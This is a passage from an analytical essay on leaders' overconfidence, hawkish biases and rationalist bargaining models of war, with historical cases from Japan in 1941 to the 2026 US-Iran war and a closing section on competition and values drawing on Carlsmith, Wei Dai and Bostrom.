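
The errors also seem fairly easy to reduce. Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They scored better, averaging 0.274 against 0.291 for the others, almost entirely because they were less certain. They still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, and each official took only one survey, so it's unclear whether the benefit lasts.

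Most of this overconfidence is overprecision, or being too sure of an estimate. An official can be too sure that an attack will fail as well as too sure that it will succeed. But Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever statement the question contained. He asked some officials whether the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others whether Boko Haram had killed more than the Islamic State. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. A staff asked whether its own attack will succeed may therefore rate its chances higher than one asked whether the enemy's defence will hold. If both sides ask about their own success, this could lead to mutual optimism, in which each expects so much from war that no settlement satisfies both. Officials asked whether the enemy will attack would overestimate that chance too,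 so the same tendency can increase fear as well as confidence.

Officials presumably think harder about real decisions than about a survey. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found that the analysts had been too cautious. Friedman replies that first impressions influence later analysis, and that leaders often rely on them anyway. He cites senior members of George W. Bush's administration, who made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

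### Whether biases favour hawks

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued more broadly in 2007 that nearly all the biases psychologists had recently discovered would make leaders find hawkish advisers more persuasive than they should. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), they set out the argument in full for seven biases, including positive illusions.

Some of the other biases concern the enemy's motives. In one experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed the writers' real opinions. Even when they knew that a writer had not chosen which side to take, they assumed that the essay largely reflected the writer's own view. A government that makes the same mistake will see hostility in an enemy's moves and overlook the pressures behind them. People also tend to think that their own intentions are obvious to others. As UN forces advanced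 towards the Chinese border in the Korean War, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, thought that China could not possibly feel threatened, but China sent in hundreds of thousands of troops.

Other biases make concessions harder. People who had just received a mug wanted about $7 to part with it, while others valued the same mug at $3.50. If governments feel the same way about territory or weapons, each side in a fair exchange will think it is giving up more than it gets. A government may also focus on how useful a territory would be in a war and forget that giving it up could prevent one. Suppose that a state which keeps a disputed region has a 40% chance of war, and a 20% chance of losing if war comes. Giving the region back lowers the chance of war to 10% but raises the chance of losing that war to 30%. The state's overall chance of fighting and losing a war therefore falls from 8%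 to 3%. Kahneman and Renshon think Israeli hawks made this mistake when they opposed returning the Sinai to Egypt in the 1970s.

Of the seven biases, only positive illusions and a willingness to gamble to avoid a certain loss are forms of boldness. Most of the others make leaders suspicious or reluctant to give things up, so a frightened government could be as hawkish as a bold one.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that false beliefs do not necessarily lead to bad results. In a letter reprinted in *Disagreement Case Study*, he argued that biases evolved because they help people signal their determination and ability, and that nations might be better off biased too. Kahneman and Renshon replied that a level of aggression suited to small prehistoric bands may not suit an age of nuclear weapons. Hanson answered that nobody yet knew whether we had too much or too little bias, and that he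 had never claimed our biases were perfect. He also considered another explanation, that hawkish talk signals loyalty and so helps the speaker at the group's expense.

Hanson is right that a false belief isn't necessarily harmful. But he had no evidence that nations gain from hawkish biases, and if his explanation based on loyalty is correct, a nation has good reason to resist them.

Loss aversion poses another problem for Kahneman and Renshon. They use it to explain why governments refuse concessions, but it should also make satisfied states reluctant to start wars, because a government at peace has a great deal to lose by attacking. They themselves report that most people refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. They also admit that the evidence comes from experiments that did not involve conflict, that they have found no deep reason for the pattern, and that psychology cannot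 confidently predict what national leaders will do.

### Leaders who fight more

In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Horowitz, Stam and Ellis compared the backgrounds of leaders around the world with their records of starting conflicts. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were more likely to start conflicts. These findings are about how often leaders start conflicts, and they are little evidence of how those conflicts turn out.

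The findings also depend on who gets the blame for a war. The War on the Rocks review *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War* points out that the book relies on a database in which the Croatian president Franjo Tudjman started the Bosnian war and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic largely escapes blame. A dangerous leader can also succeed. By the time Tudjman died in 1999, Croatia was independent and had recovered the territory it lost in 1991.

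The political scientist John Harden studied the personalities of American presidents from 1897 to 2008. In an early version of this work, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2020), he argued that most leaders prefer fights they can win easily, while more narcissistic ones prefer to take on high-status states by themselves. He also found that wars lasted longer under more narcissistic presidents. In *On Narcissism and War*, Harden (2022) argues that a leader's personality matters to how wars end, along with the factors research usually emphasizes: the balance of power, outside intervention and democratic accountability.

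Harden's results concern whom presidents fight and for how long, and they do not show that narcissistic presidents achieved less. Only nineteen presidents held office in this period, and the experts who rated their personalities already knew about their wars. Narcissism also differs from overconfidence, since a narcissistic president who knows a war is going badly may continue it to avoid the humiliation of ending it.

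#### Dictators whom nobody can remove

Jessica Weeks has studied both how often leaders fight and how well they do. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she argued that insiders in some dictatorships can punish a leader for a foreign policy failure, much as voters can in a democracy. She extended the argument in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), which compares four types of dictatorship. The table gives her main results, as described in reviews of the book by Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*).

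| Type | Who can remove the leader | Starting disputes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian insiders | About as often as democracies | About as good as democracies' |
| Junta | Military officers | More often | Not clearly different |
| Boss (civilian leader) | Nobody, in practice | More often | More defeats |
| Strongman (military leader) | Nobody, in practice | Most often | More defeats |

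China after Mao is an example of a machine, and Iraq under Saddam Hussein is an example of rule by a boss. Weeks calls both bosses and strongmen personalist leaders. They started more disputes than other leaders and were more likely to lose, but they were much more likely to stay in power after a defeat.

Personalist leaders may be bold for several reasons. They have less to lose from a war if defeat would not remove them from power. They may also be overconfident because advisers tell them what they want to hear, as PRIO's *Why Putin is Losing* emphasizes. And many rose to power through violence, which may have taught them that it works. Weeks's statistics show only the combined effect of these influences. Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers, adds that a country's type of government usually stays the same for years, so it cannot explain why a dictator attacks in one year and not in another.

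### Fighting to stay in office

Goemans and other researchers explain many risky wars by rulers' fear of losing power. Suppose a ruler expects a coup and has a 20% chance of surviving it. If he goes to war, his army has a 30% chance of winning. War would raise his chance of keeping power from 20% to 30%, since he would survive a victory but not a defeat. For his country, victory is worth 50 and defeat is worth −100, so the average result is a loss of 55. The ruler knows these figures and is not fond of risk. He attacks because he would get much of the benefit of a victory, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a defeat.

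George Downs and David Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection" in 1994. The same reasoning can lead a leader to prolong a losing war, because once defeat is certain to end the leader's career, a large defeat is no worse for the leader than a small one. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans used this to explain why Germany kept fighting for large gains in the First World War as its prospects worsened. He argued that leaders of moderately repressive governments risk exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, so they have little reason to accept one.

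Chiozza and Goemans (2011), in *Leaders and International Conflict*, tested whether insecurity could also lead leaders to start conflicts. They found that leaders in danger of removal by force were more likely to start one, while those who risked only an ordinary loss of office were less likely to. Unlike Weeks's personalist leaders, who fight because they have little to fear from defeat, these leaders fight because they fear being overthrown if they stay at peace. Both kinds of leader can have reason to fight without overestimating their chance of winning.

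Weeks and Goemans disagree about Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Weeks doubts that its ruler, General Leopoldo Galtieri, feared punishment, since few of his recent predecessors had been punished. Goemans replies with figures for 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982. Of the 38% who lost it irregularly, for example in a coup, about three quarters went into exile or prison or died. Only about a tenth of those who left office in the normal way were punished. The head of the navy, Jorge Anaya, had also supported Galtieri's rise on condition that Galtieri act on the islands, so Galtieri could have lost his position if he did nothing.

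This is a plausible motive, but Galtieri was probably overconfident as well. The junta did not expect Britain to send a fleet 8,000 miles to take the islands back. It may have thought it was choosing an easy way out of its troubles rather than a desperate one. To show that a leader knowingly gambled, historians need evidence of what the leader privately thought the odds were.

### Four decisions for war

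As in the earlier example of the two leaders who both attack, an overconfident leader would stop if they had better information about the odds. A leader who already knows the odds and accepts them would need a better offer instead. Historical records sometimes show whether a government needed better information or a better offer.

#### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders had serious doubts about a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, told the prime minister in 1940 that he could fight hard for the first six months or a year but had no confidence after that. Officials knew that American industry was many times larger than Japan's, so more information about American shipyards would have made little difference.

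A better offer from the United States might have prevented war. In November 1941, Japan proposed to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina if the United States resumed oil sales, among other conditions. The United States refused and insisted that Japan leave China as well, which the Japanese army would not accept. The Japanese government then had to choose between what it saw as certain decline and a war it would probably lose.

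Many people gamble to avoid a certain loss. Kahneman and Renshon describe a choice between losing $900 for certain and taking a 90% chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is the same, but a large majority choose the gamble. Most people are more cautious about gains, and would take a sure $850 over a 90% chance of winning $1,000. A government's risk aversion may therefore depend on its circumstances as well as its temperament, and a state that is cautious while things are going well may become reckless when it expects to lose what it has.

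But Japan was also overconfident. Its plan for ending the war relied on Germany defeating Britain and on the Americans losing the will to continue. Japanese leaders judged American industry fairly accurately but underestimated American determination. Japan lost the empire it had gone to war to protect, and about three million Japanese people died.

#### Russia in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a clearer case of overconfidence. Dominic Johnson, in RSIS's *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), notes that Russia overestimated its own army and underestimated Ukraine's resistance and the foreign help Ukraine would receive. Russia's early attempt to seize Kyiv makes sense only if its leaders expected little opposition. Vladimir Putin expected the war to last days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Questions Should Leaders Ask Before Going to War?* (2026), and after four and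 a half years he was no closer to his aims.

However, Johnson acknowledges that many foreign observers also expected a quick Russian victory, though they had no Russian advisers flattering them and no personal stake in the army's reputation. A leader who was not especially vain might have made much the same forecast in February 2022, so some of the error came from poor information about both armies. Overconfidence better explains why Russia prepared so little in case the forecast was wrong.

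Tierney (2024), in *The Iron Dice*, draws attention to another belief that can lead to war, the belief that war is inevitable. On the day of the invasion of Ukraine, Putin said that a showdown was only a matter of time. A leader who believes this may attack at poor odds without overestimating the chance of winning. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of winning now but only 15% in five years. If war is certain, attacking now gives it better odds. If waiting leaves only an even chance of war, it cuts the risk of defeat from 70% to about 43%.

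Fatalistic talk may also be an excuse. Tierney argues that leaders tend to take credit for good outcomes and blame fate for bad ones, partly to protect their self-image. After Russia took Crimea almost without bloodshed in 2014, Putin presented the annexation as Russia's own free decision. He became more fatalistic as Russia's losses in the war in Ukraine grew. Much of his fatalism therefore probably came after the decision to invade and did not cause it.

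#### Prussia in 1866 and 1870

Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, took large risks but prepared for them more carefully. Many observers expected Austria to win the war of 1866. Before it began, Bismarck allied with Italy, which forced Austria to fight on two fronts, and took care to keep France neutral. He reportedly told the British ambassador that he would die in the last charge if Prussia lost, so he evidently knew that he might lose.

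Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks. The king wanted to punish Austria further, but Bismarck insisted on a quick peace that took no Austrian land for Prussia, because a longer war might have brought France in. A more overconfident leader would probably have kept fighting and given the other powers a reason to unite against him.

In 1870, Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador to make the meeting sound like a quarrel, then published it. France declared war. Its war minister had promised that the army was ready down to the last gaiter button, but mobilization was chaotic and no ally came to help. Within seven weeks, the Germans had captured the French emperor and a large part of his army. Lists of wars usually name France as the initiator, so the war counts as a defeat for the side that started it, even though it was also a success for Bismarck,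 a bold leader who had provoked France into declaring war.

Bismarck's victories are evidence for combining low risk aversion with accurate beliefs, but he is famous partly because his gambles succeeded. In the decisive battle of 1866, one of the Prussian armies arrived hours after the fighting began. Had it come too late, historians might call the same preparations reckless. His judgement was also imperfect, as Germany's annexation of Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871 helped make France a lasting enemy.

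#### The United States and Iran in 2026

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 30 September, with the war still going on, James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations called it a quagmire. He argued that Donald Trump's administration had never settled what it wanted to achieve or asked how Iran might offset America's overwhelming military advantage. He said the war had also shown how much the United States depends on small numbers of weapons that are hard to replace.

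Trump's supporters see his unpredictability as a deliberate strategy. *Trump's narcissistic tendencies raise alarm about the war in Iran* (2026), an opinion article published in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in April, rejected this view and used research on narcissistic leaders to predict that the war would end neither well nor soon. The prediction about the war's length has held up so far. But the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq also lasted longer than expected, under leaders with very different personalities, so the length of this war is weak evidence about Trump's personality.

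If Lindsay is right, the administration overestimated what military superiority would achieve, as Bush's did in Iraq. Low risk aversion would be a better explanation if officials had considered a long war and accepted the danger, perhaps because they thought leaving Iran alone was worse. Their private assessments would help settle this, but historians may have to wait years to read them.

Lindsay places the war in a long American tradition of expecting quick success, going back to Thomas Jefferson's prediction in 1812 that taking Canada would be "a mere matter of marching". His examples show that the mistake is common. But he names the Spanish-American War as the only major war the United States won quickly and decisively, which leaves out the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq was driven out of Kuwait in about six weeks. A list that included the quick victories would show more fairly how often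 American confidence is misplaced.

### Readiness to fight and results

The evidence that bold leaders fight more is much better than the evidence that they do worse. The main evidence that they do worse comes from Weeks's results on personalist leaders, which cover disputes short of war as well as wars. Her results are therefore more informative than a count of wars alone, which misses threats that succeed without a war.

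But personalist leaders may lose because they have bad armies. A dictator who fears a coup often replaces capable officers with loyal ones, limits realistic training and stops units from communicating. Alexander Downes, another of the reviewers, describes research showing that these measures make an army fight worse. If so, even a cautious dictator would lose more often than a democratic leader with the same number of soldiers. A dictator who took this weakness into account would start fewer wars. Personalist leaders start more, which still suggests poor judgement or indifference to the risk, but it doesn't show how many of their defeats a more hesitant leader would have avoided.

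The numbers are also small for some types of government. Juntas fought only eight wars in Weeks's data, four of them Japan's, and lost three. She counts two of Japan's wars, the war with China and a 1939 border war with the Soviet Union, as draws. Alex Weisiger, who also reviewed the book, thinks it would be just as reasonable to count both as defeats, which would raise the juntas' losses to five. He also points out that most machines were communist, so their caution and success may be partly due to ideology or party organization.

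Even where the evidence of worse results is strongest, the results are worse for the country and not necessarily for its leader. Weeks said in an interview with On Wisconsin (*Jessica Weeks*, 2018) that personalist leaders fight very risky wars without much concern that insiders will try to remove them. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after his defeat in Kuwait.

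## What happens when rivals shed their hesitation

A government that thought hesitation was holding it back could try to get rid of it by deliberately changing its own beliefs, emotions or attitude to risk (self-modification). How much this would help depends on what the rivals would otherwise do, and usually they would bargain under the threat of war rather than fight.

### War as a failed bargain

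War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to accept that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that to explain war between rational states, one must therefore show what stops them from making such a deal. Showing that a state expects to gain by fighting isn't enough, because it might gain more from a settlement.

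Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and the war costs each side 5. Each side's war value, its average payoff from fighting after costs, is 45. Neither should accept less, but any division that gives A between 45 and 55 is better for both than war. Fearon calls this range the bargaining range. If the two sides are otherwise alike, an equal split is the natural result.

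The range exists only if the states can divide what they want or compensate each other for it. Fearon thinks they usually can. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon also assumes that neither side enjoys risk. He compares a leader who enjoys risk to a compulsive gambler, willing to keep betting until the state is gone. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, but allows that Hitler may have been.

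*A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) questions another common assumption, that leaders always want the largest possible share. Leaders are sometimes most popular when they accept an equal division, because the public thinks it fair. But hostile talk from a foreign leader makes the same compromise look imposed from abroad. A rival that advertises its boldness may therefore make it harder for the other government to concede.

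Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. First, each state knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and can get a better deal by exaggerating them. Second, a state may be unable to commit to keeping a deal, particularly if it expects to grow stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to a race to develop superintelligent AI.

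### Why two optimists might fight

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the extreme case of mutual optimism, A and B would both be certain of victory. Each would value war at 95, so no division of 100 could satisfy both.

Blainey blamed such disagreements largely on moods that had no basis in fact. Fearon points out that this explanation relies on irrationality. Fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if at least one knows something the other does not.

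In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that two rational states should not fight out of mutual optimism, even if they have secret information. They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number gains 1, the player with the lower number loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody gains or loses anything.

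Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play, since it beats more numbers than it loses to. But Bob would reason the same way and refuse to play with anything below 4, so Alice's 4 could never win. If both players therefore refuse to play with a 4, a 5 will only meet a 5 or a 6, and cannot win either. Even a 6 would only meet another 6, and both players would pay the fee for a tie, so they never play. Similarly, a state with good secret information should lose some confidence when it sees that its opponent is also willing to fight.

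Overconfidence can survive this reasoning. Suppose Alice believes that her die is always worth one more than it shows. A 6 looks like a 7 to her, and she will play it whatever she concludes about Bob. If Bob makes the same mistake about his own die and both roll a 6, they will both play, tie and pay the fee. Fey and Ramsay show that their result holds for some imperfect reasoners, including leaders who take information at face value, but certain other errors make mutually optimistic wars possible.

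In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar objected that Fey and Ramsay's model rules out war by assumption. In that model, war happens only if both sides stand firm, so either side can impose a settlement on an opponent that would rather fight. Slantchev and Tarar show that if a similar assumption held when the sides bargain over terms, a state that is happy with things as they are could prevent war forever by repeatedly making worthless offers.

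In their own explanation, an opponent can refuse an offer and attack. Suppose B does not know whether A is strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. With costs of 5 again, a strong A would refuse anything below 55 and a weak A anything below 35. B can offer 55, which A will accept either way, and keep 45. If B offers 35 instead, it keeps 65 if A is weak, but a strong A will attack, and that war is worth only 35 to B.

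The low offer is better for B on average if the chance that A is strong is below two thirds. B can therefore knowingly and rationally risk war to get better terms. War breaks out when B is confident enough to make the low offer and A is strong enough to refuse it, which Slantchev and Tarar count as mutual optimism. Overconfidence can make the low offer a bad gamble. If the chance that A is strong is really 80% but B thinks it is 50%, B will make the low offer and get 41 on average instead of a certain 45.

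#### When holding back looks like weakness

In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) studied disputes in which either side could start a war by itself. They found that war did not require both sides to be optimistic, and that the possibility of one optimistic side was enough to create some risk of war. In one of their examples, two pessimistic sides go to war.

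In that example, each state has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden vulnerability. A sound state has a 65% chance of beating a vulnerable one and an even chance against another sound one, so its average chance is 55%. If fighting does a state 10 points of damage and peace is worth 50, attacking seems to be worth only 45 to a sound state. But if all sound states attack, a sound state's own decision matters only when its opponent holds back, which only vulnerable states do. Attacking a vulnerable opponent is worth 55, more than peace, so each sound state does better to attack.

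Peace is also stable in this example. If nobody attacks, holding back reveals nothing about a state's strength, and sound states have no reason to start a war. Hesitation is therefore harmless until strong states stop hesitating, when it becomes a sign of weakness.

### One overconfident rival, then two

A and B again have even odds, and each would lose 5 by fighting. If A changes itself to believe its chance of winning is 58%, and B can see this, A puts its war value at 53. B still judges the odds correctly and will concede up to 55, so they settle near the middle of that range, at 54 for A and 46 for B. If B made itself equally overconfident, each would demand at least 53 and they would fight. The table shows what they would actually get, with A's share first.

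| | B accurate | B overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| **A accurate** | 50, 50 | 46, 54 |
| **A overconfident** | 54, 46 | 45, 45 (war) |

A gains if it alone becomes overconfident. This costs B 4, but B would lose another 1 by copying A, so it does better to stay accurate and accept the worse deal. As in the game of chicken, boldness helps only if the rival can see it and gives way.

B could, however, also overrate itself, though by less than A does. If B overrated its chance by 2 points, it would demand at least 47, and the only possible division would be 53 for A and 47 for B, which gives B 1 more than if it had stayed accurate. In this example, the rivals can settle if their overestimates total no more than 10 points, the combined cost of the war. Within that limit, each gains by overrating itself a little more.

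This could use up the margin that protects them from war. If both overrated their chances by 5 points, they would still split the territory equally, so neither would gain anything. But each would now demand at least half, which would shrink the bargaining range from 10 points wide to only an equal split. Any further overestimate by either side would then start a war.

Rivals can overestimate their chances by more without going to war when they would lose more by fighting. If each side would lose 10 in a war, whoever won, two rivals who both believed they had a 58% chance of winning would demand only 48 each and could still share the territory equally. B would then gain by matching A's confidence, because its share would rise from 46 to 50 without a war.

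### When boldness also helps in battle

So far, confidence has changed what A demands but not how well A fights. Now suppose boldness also adds 5 percentage points to a side's true chance of winning against a hesitant opponent, perhaps because its troops hold out longer. If both sides are bold, the advantages cancel out. Each side still loses 5 by going to war.

A's true chance against a hesitant B is now 55%. A still overrates itself by 8 points, so it believes its chance is 63% and demands at least 58. B knows its own chance has fallen to 45%, so it values war at 40 and will concede up to 60. They settle at about 59 for A and 41 for B.

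| | B hesitant | B bold |
|---|---|---|
| **A hesitant** | 50, 50 | 41, 59 |
| **A bold** | 59, 41 | 45, 45 (war) |

B now gets 45 by matching A and 41 by staying as it was, so it does better to match. Each side gains by being bold whatever the other does, yet they end up with 45 each when they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A small improvement in A's fighting turns one situation into the other. If boldness adds *b* points to A's true odds, B's share falls to 46 − *b*, so matching becomes worthwhile once *b* exceeds 1. The threshold depends on the invented figures, but in this example the pressure to follow comes from the improvement in fighting. The experiments on performance give only limited support for such an improvement, mostly in tasks that depend on persistence.

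The same improvement in fighting could lead B to attack before A has changed. If a war would settle the dispute for good, B gets 45 by fighting now and only 41 by waiting. A could promise to keep the equal split, but once it was bold it could demand 59, and B has no way to enforce the promise. This is the kind of commitment problem Fearon describes. Without the improvement, B would get 46 by waiting and would have no reason to attack first.

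A would therefore want to hide the change until it was complete, and only then make sure that B noticed.

### Losing the fear of risk

A rival could instead keep accurate beliefs and become less risk-averse. The next table uses Fearon's model to show the smallest share of the territory that A would accept instead of fighting a war with an even chance of winning all of it or none. It sets the cost of war at 5 points on A's scale of satisfaction, where 100 means having the whole territory.

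| A's attitude to risk | Least A would accept |
|---|---|
| Strongly risk-averse (square root) | 20 |
| Risk-neutral | 45 |
| Slightly risk-loving (power 1.2) | 51 |
| More risk-loving (power 1.5) | 59 |

Two strongly risk-averse rivals would share the territory equally. If A became risk-neutral, Nash's bargaining rule would give it about 64% and B 36%. If B then became risk-neutral too, they would return to an equal split without fighting. B therefore has a strong reason to follow A, even if boldness doesn't strengthen A's army.

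The result changes if A becomes risk-loving. A slightly risk-loving A would get about 53 from a risk-neutral B. If B became equally risk-loving, each would demand at least 51 and they would fight, so B should stay risk-neutral and accept 47. A more risk-loving A would demand at least 59, but a risk-neutral B would concede at most 55, so they would fight even though only A had changed.

Becoming risk-neutral is also less safe when rivals are unsure of each other's strength. In the earlier example based on Slantchev and Tarar's model, a risk-neutral B made the low offer whenever the chance that A was strong was below two thirds. A strongly risk-averse B would do so only if the chance was below about 30%. If the chance is 50%, the risk-averse B concedes enough to avoid war and keeps 45, while the risk-neutral B gets 50 on average but goes to war half the time.

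### Getting the benefit without changing oneself

Some hesitation comes from a bad decision rule. A better rule can remove it without any false belief, as in the claiming game. Here, that rule would be for A to refuse any offer below its war value of 45.

The better rule protects A from being left with almost nothing, but it does not get A the 54 that overconfidence did. To get 54, A must convince B that it would refuse anything less than 53. A binding commitment might do this, such as a law that no government can give up territory without a referendum. B would have to believe that the law would hold and that voters would reject a smaller share. If both states passed such laws, they would fight and get 45 each, as they would if both were overconfident.

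A commitment does have one advantage over a changed temperament, because A can limit it to a single dispute. An overconfident government would carry its overconfidence into the next dispute, where the odds might be worse or the war more destructive.

#### Hawkish delegates

A country can also leave the bargaining to someone who is keener on war than its citizens are. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Jackson and Morelli modelled leaders who receive a larger share of the gains from war than of the losses. They call the ratio of these shares the leader's political bias. A leader who gets 3% of what the country wins but bears 1% of what it loses has a bias of 3, and an unbiased leader has a bias of 1.

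In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each side 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. War costs each country 10 on average, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid it. A leader with a bias of 3 counts gains three times as heavily as losses. For this leader, the even chance of winning 40 is worth 60, against expected losses of 30 (20 from possible defeat and 10 from fighting). A payment from the other side also counts triple, so this leader will attack unless paid at least 10.

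| Leaders | What happens | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unbiased | Peace, no payment | 100 | 100 |
| First has a bias of 3 | Second pays 10 | 110 | 90 |
| Both have a bias of 3 | War | 90 on average | 90 on average |

The second country gains nothing by appointing a hawk of its own, because it ends up with 90 whether it does that or pays. If the first country's leader had a bias of only 2, the second country would end up with 95 by paying 5, but only 90 by appointing a similar leader. As with overconfidence, one side gains by being bold, and the other side's best response is to give way.

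Jackson and Morelli prove that, if countries can make payments and keep their agreements, there is always an equilibrium without war in which at least one country has a leader biased towards war. There can also be equilibria in which both countries choose extreme hawks and fight, though these seem less likely to Jackson and Morelli. In these equilibria, each country chooses an extreme hawk only because it expects the other to do the same.

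The choice of leader is more dangerous when a country cannot foresee what that leader will face. In another example, the winner of a war takes either 40 or 60 from the loser, and the countries learn which only after choosing their leaders. A leader with a bias of 3 gets a payment of 10 if the prize is 40 but starts a war if it is 60. A leader with a bias of 2 avoids war in both cases but gets only 5 if the prize is 40. In this example, the first country should choose the leader with a bias of 3 if it is more than 80% sure that the prize will be 40. A country that was 90% sure would accept a 10% chance of war to get the larger payment.

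*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In this model, a country that can select its leader always selects one biased towards war, and war sometimes comes only after a long delay. Neither result is evidence that real countries choose leaders for their bias towards war. Voters and ruling parties consider many other things, and a leader may become more warlike after taking office.

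A delegate can know the true odds, since Jackson and Morelli's hawks differ from their citizens only in what they stand to gain and lose. The citizens also keep their own judgement and may be able to dismiss a leader whose demands become too dangerous. Citizens lack this protection where nobody can remove the leader, as with the personalist dictators in Weeks's study.

### Changing back

Suppose A and B have both made themselves overconfident and are about to fight. A mediator offers them a way to recover accurate beliefs and share the territory equally. Each would get 50, compared with an average of 45 from the war. But their overconfidence leads each to expect 53 from the war, so both refuse.

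Two risk-neutral rivals with accurate beliefs would not have this problem, because they would know that the war was worth only 45. Rivals that had come to love risk might still refuse a certain half, because they could now prefer an even chance of everything. They might no longer care that their earlier selves would have disagreed.

One precaution would be to let someone unaffected by the change decide whether it continues. A legislature could appoint a bold commander for one year at a time, or a doctor could control the supply of a drug. But the easier the change is to reverse, the less B needs to concede, because A's bargaining advantage depends partly on B believing that the change will last. If B knows that A's confidence will wear off in a month, B can delay the talks until then, unless A is likely to attack in the meantime.

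Boldness doesn't have to be permanent to improve fighting, because soldiers need extra persistence only while the battle lasts. That persistence helps them whether or not the enemy knew about it beforehand. A state could therefore try to embolden its troops temporarily without changing its government's judgement.

The size of the change may also be hard to control. A can overrate its chance by up to 10 points and still settle with an accurate B. If it aimed for 8 but reached 11, it would demand at least 56, B would concede no more than 55, and they would go to war over a territory they could have shared. A would also be a poor judge of how much it was overrating its chance, since its estimate would seem correct to it.

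### Competition and what rivals value

Some writers on the long-term future worry more broadly that competition could wear away what people value along with their caution. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the strategy-stealing assumption, an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds, roughly, that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage in competition because they can copy whatever strategy works for others and use the resources they gain for better ends. By this reasoning, a cautious state could build the same weapons and make the same demands as a reckless one without becoming reckless itself.

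Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. One way it could fail, he suggests, is that less reflective or less cautious competitors might have an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. This is close to the claim that boldness wins, but he offers it as a possibility and gives no evidence about how often it happens. His main example is a value system he compares to locusts, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such a competitor has an advantage because it is willing to burn resources that others would want to keep, not because it overrates its chances.

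He also separates two problems that call for different remedies. The first is competition that leaves everyone worse off than necessary, as when boldness improves fighting and A and B both get 45. Both would prefer to return to 50, so they have a reason to agree on limits, though each would need to be able to check that the other was complying. The second is the locusts, and an agreement wouldn't help against them because they are getting what they want. Stopping them would mean preventing such values from arising or gaining power, and Carlsmith finds the amount of control this might require frightening too.

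In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai notes that machine learning systems often behave badly in situations unlike those they learned from, and sees no reason to think human values are different. Even an AI system that was trying to do what people wanted might therefore corrupt their values by accident. Dai is writing about AI's effects on its users, not about rivals who alter their own temperament. But people with a new emotional makeup would also be in an unfamiliar situation, and their old values might guide them badly there.

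In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines competition between computer copies of human minds. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking, including decisions about their own lives, to specialized programs, until perhaps nobody conscious is left. In another, they give up art, friendship and play for endless work. Bostrom does not predict either outcome, but he argues that competition would not necessarily preserve what we value, and that preventing such losses might require a single decision-making power at the top of the world order.

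These scenarios concern consciousness and enjoyment, and neither depends on competitors becoming overconfident or less afraid of risk. Bostrom does mention "military bravado", but as an example of a display that uses up resources and adds little of value to life. He suggests that advanced societies might need such displays less, because independent auditors could inspect competitors and confirm their qualities directly. Audits of military strength could make bluffing less useful and help rivals who judge the evidence accurately reach a settlement. They would help much less if a rival had changed itself so that it no longer believed unwelcome evidence.
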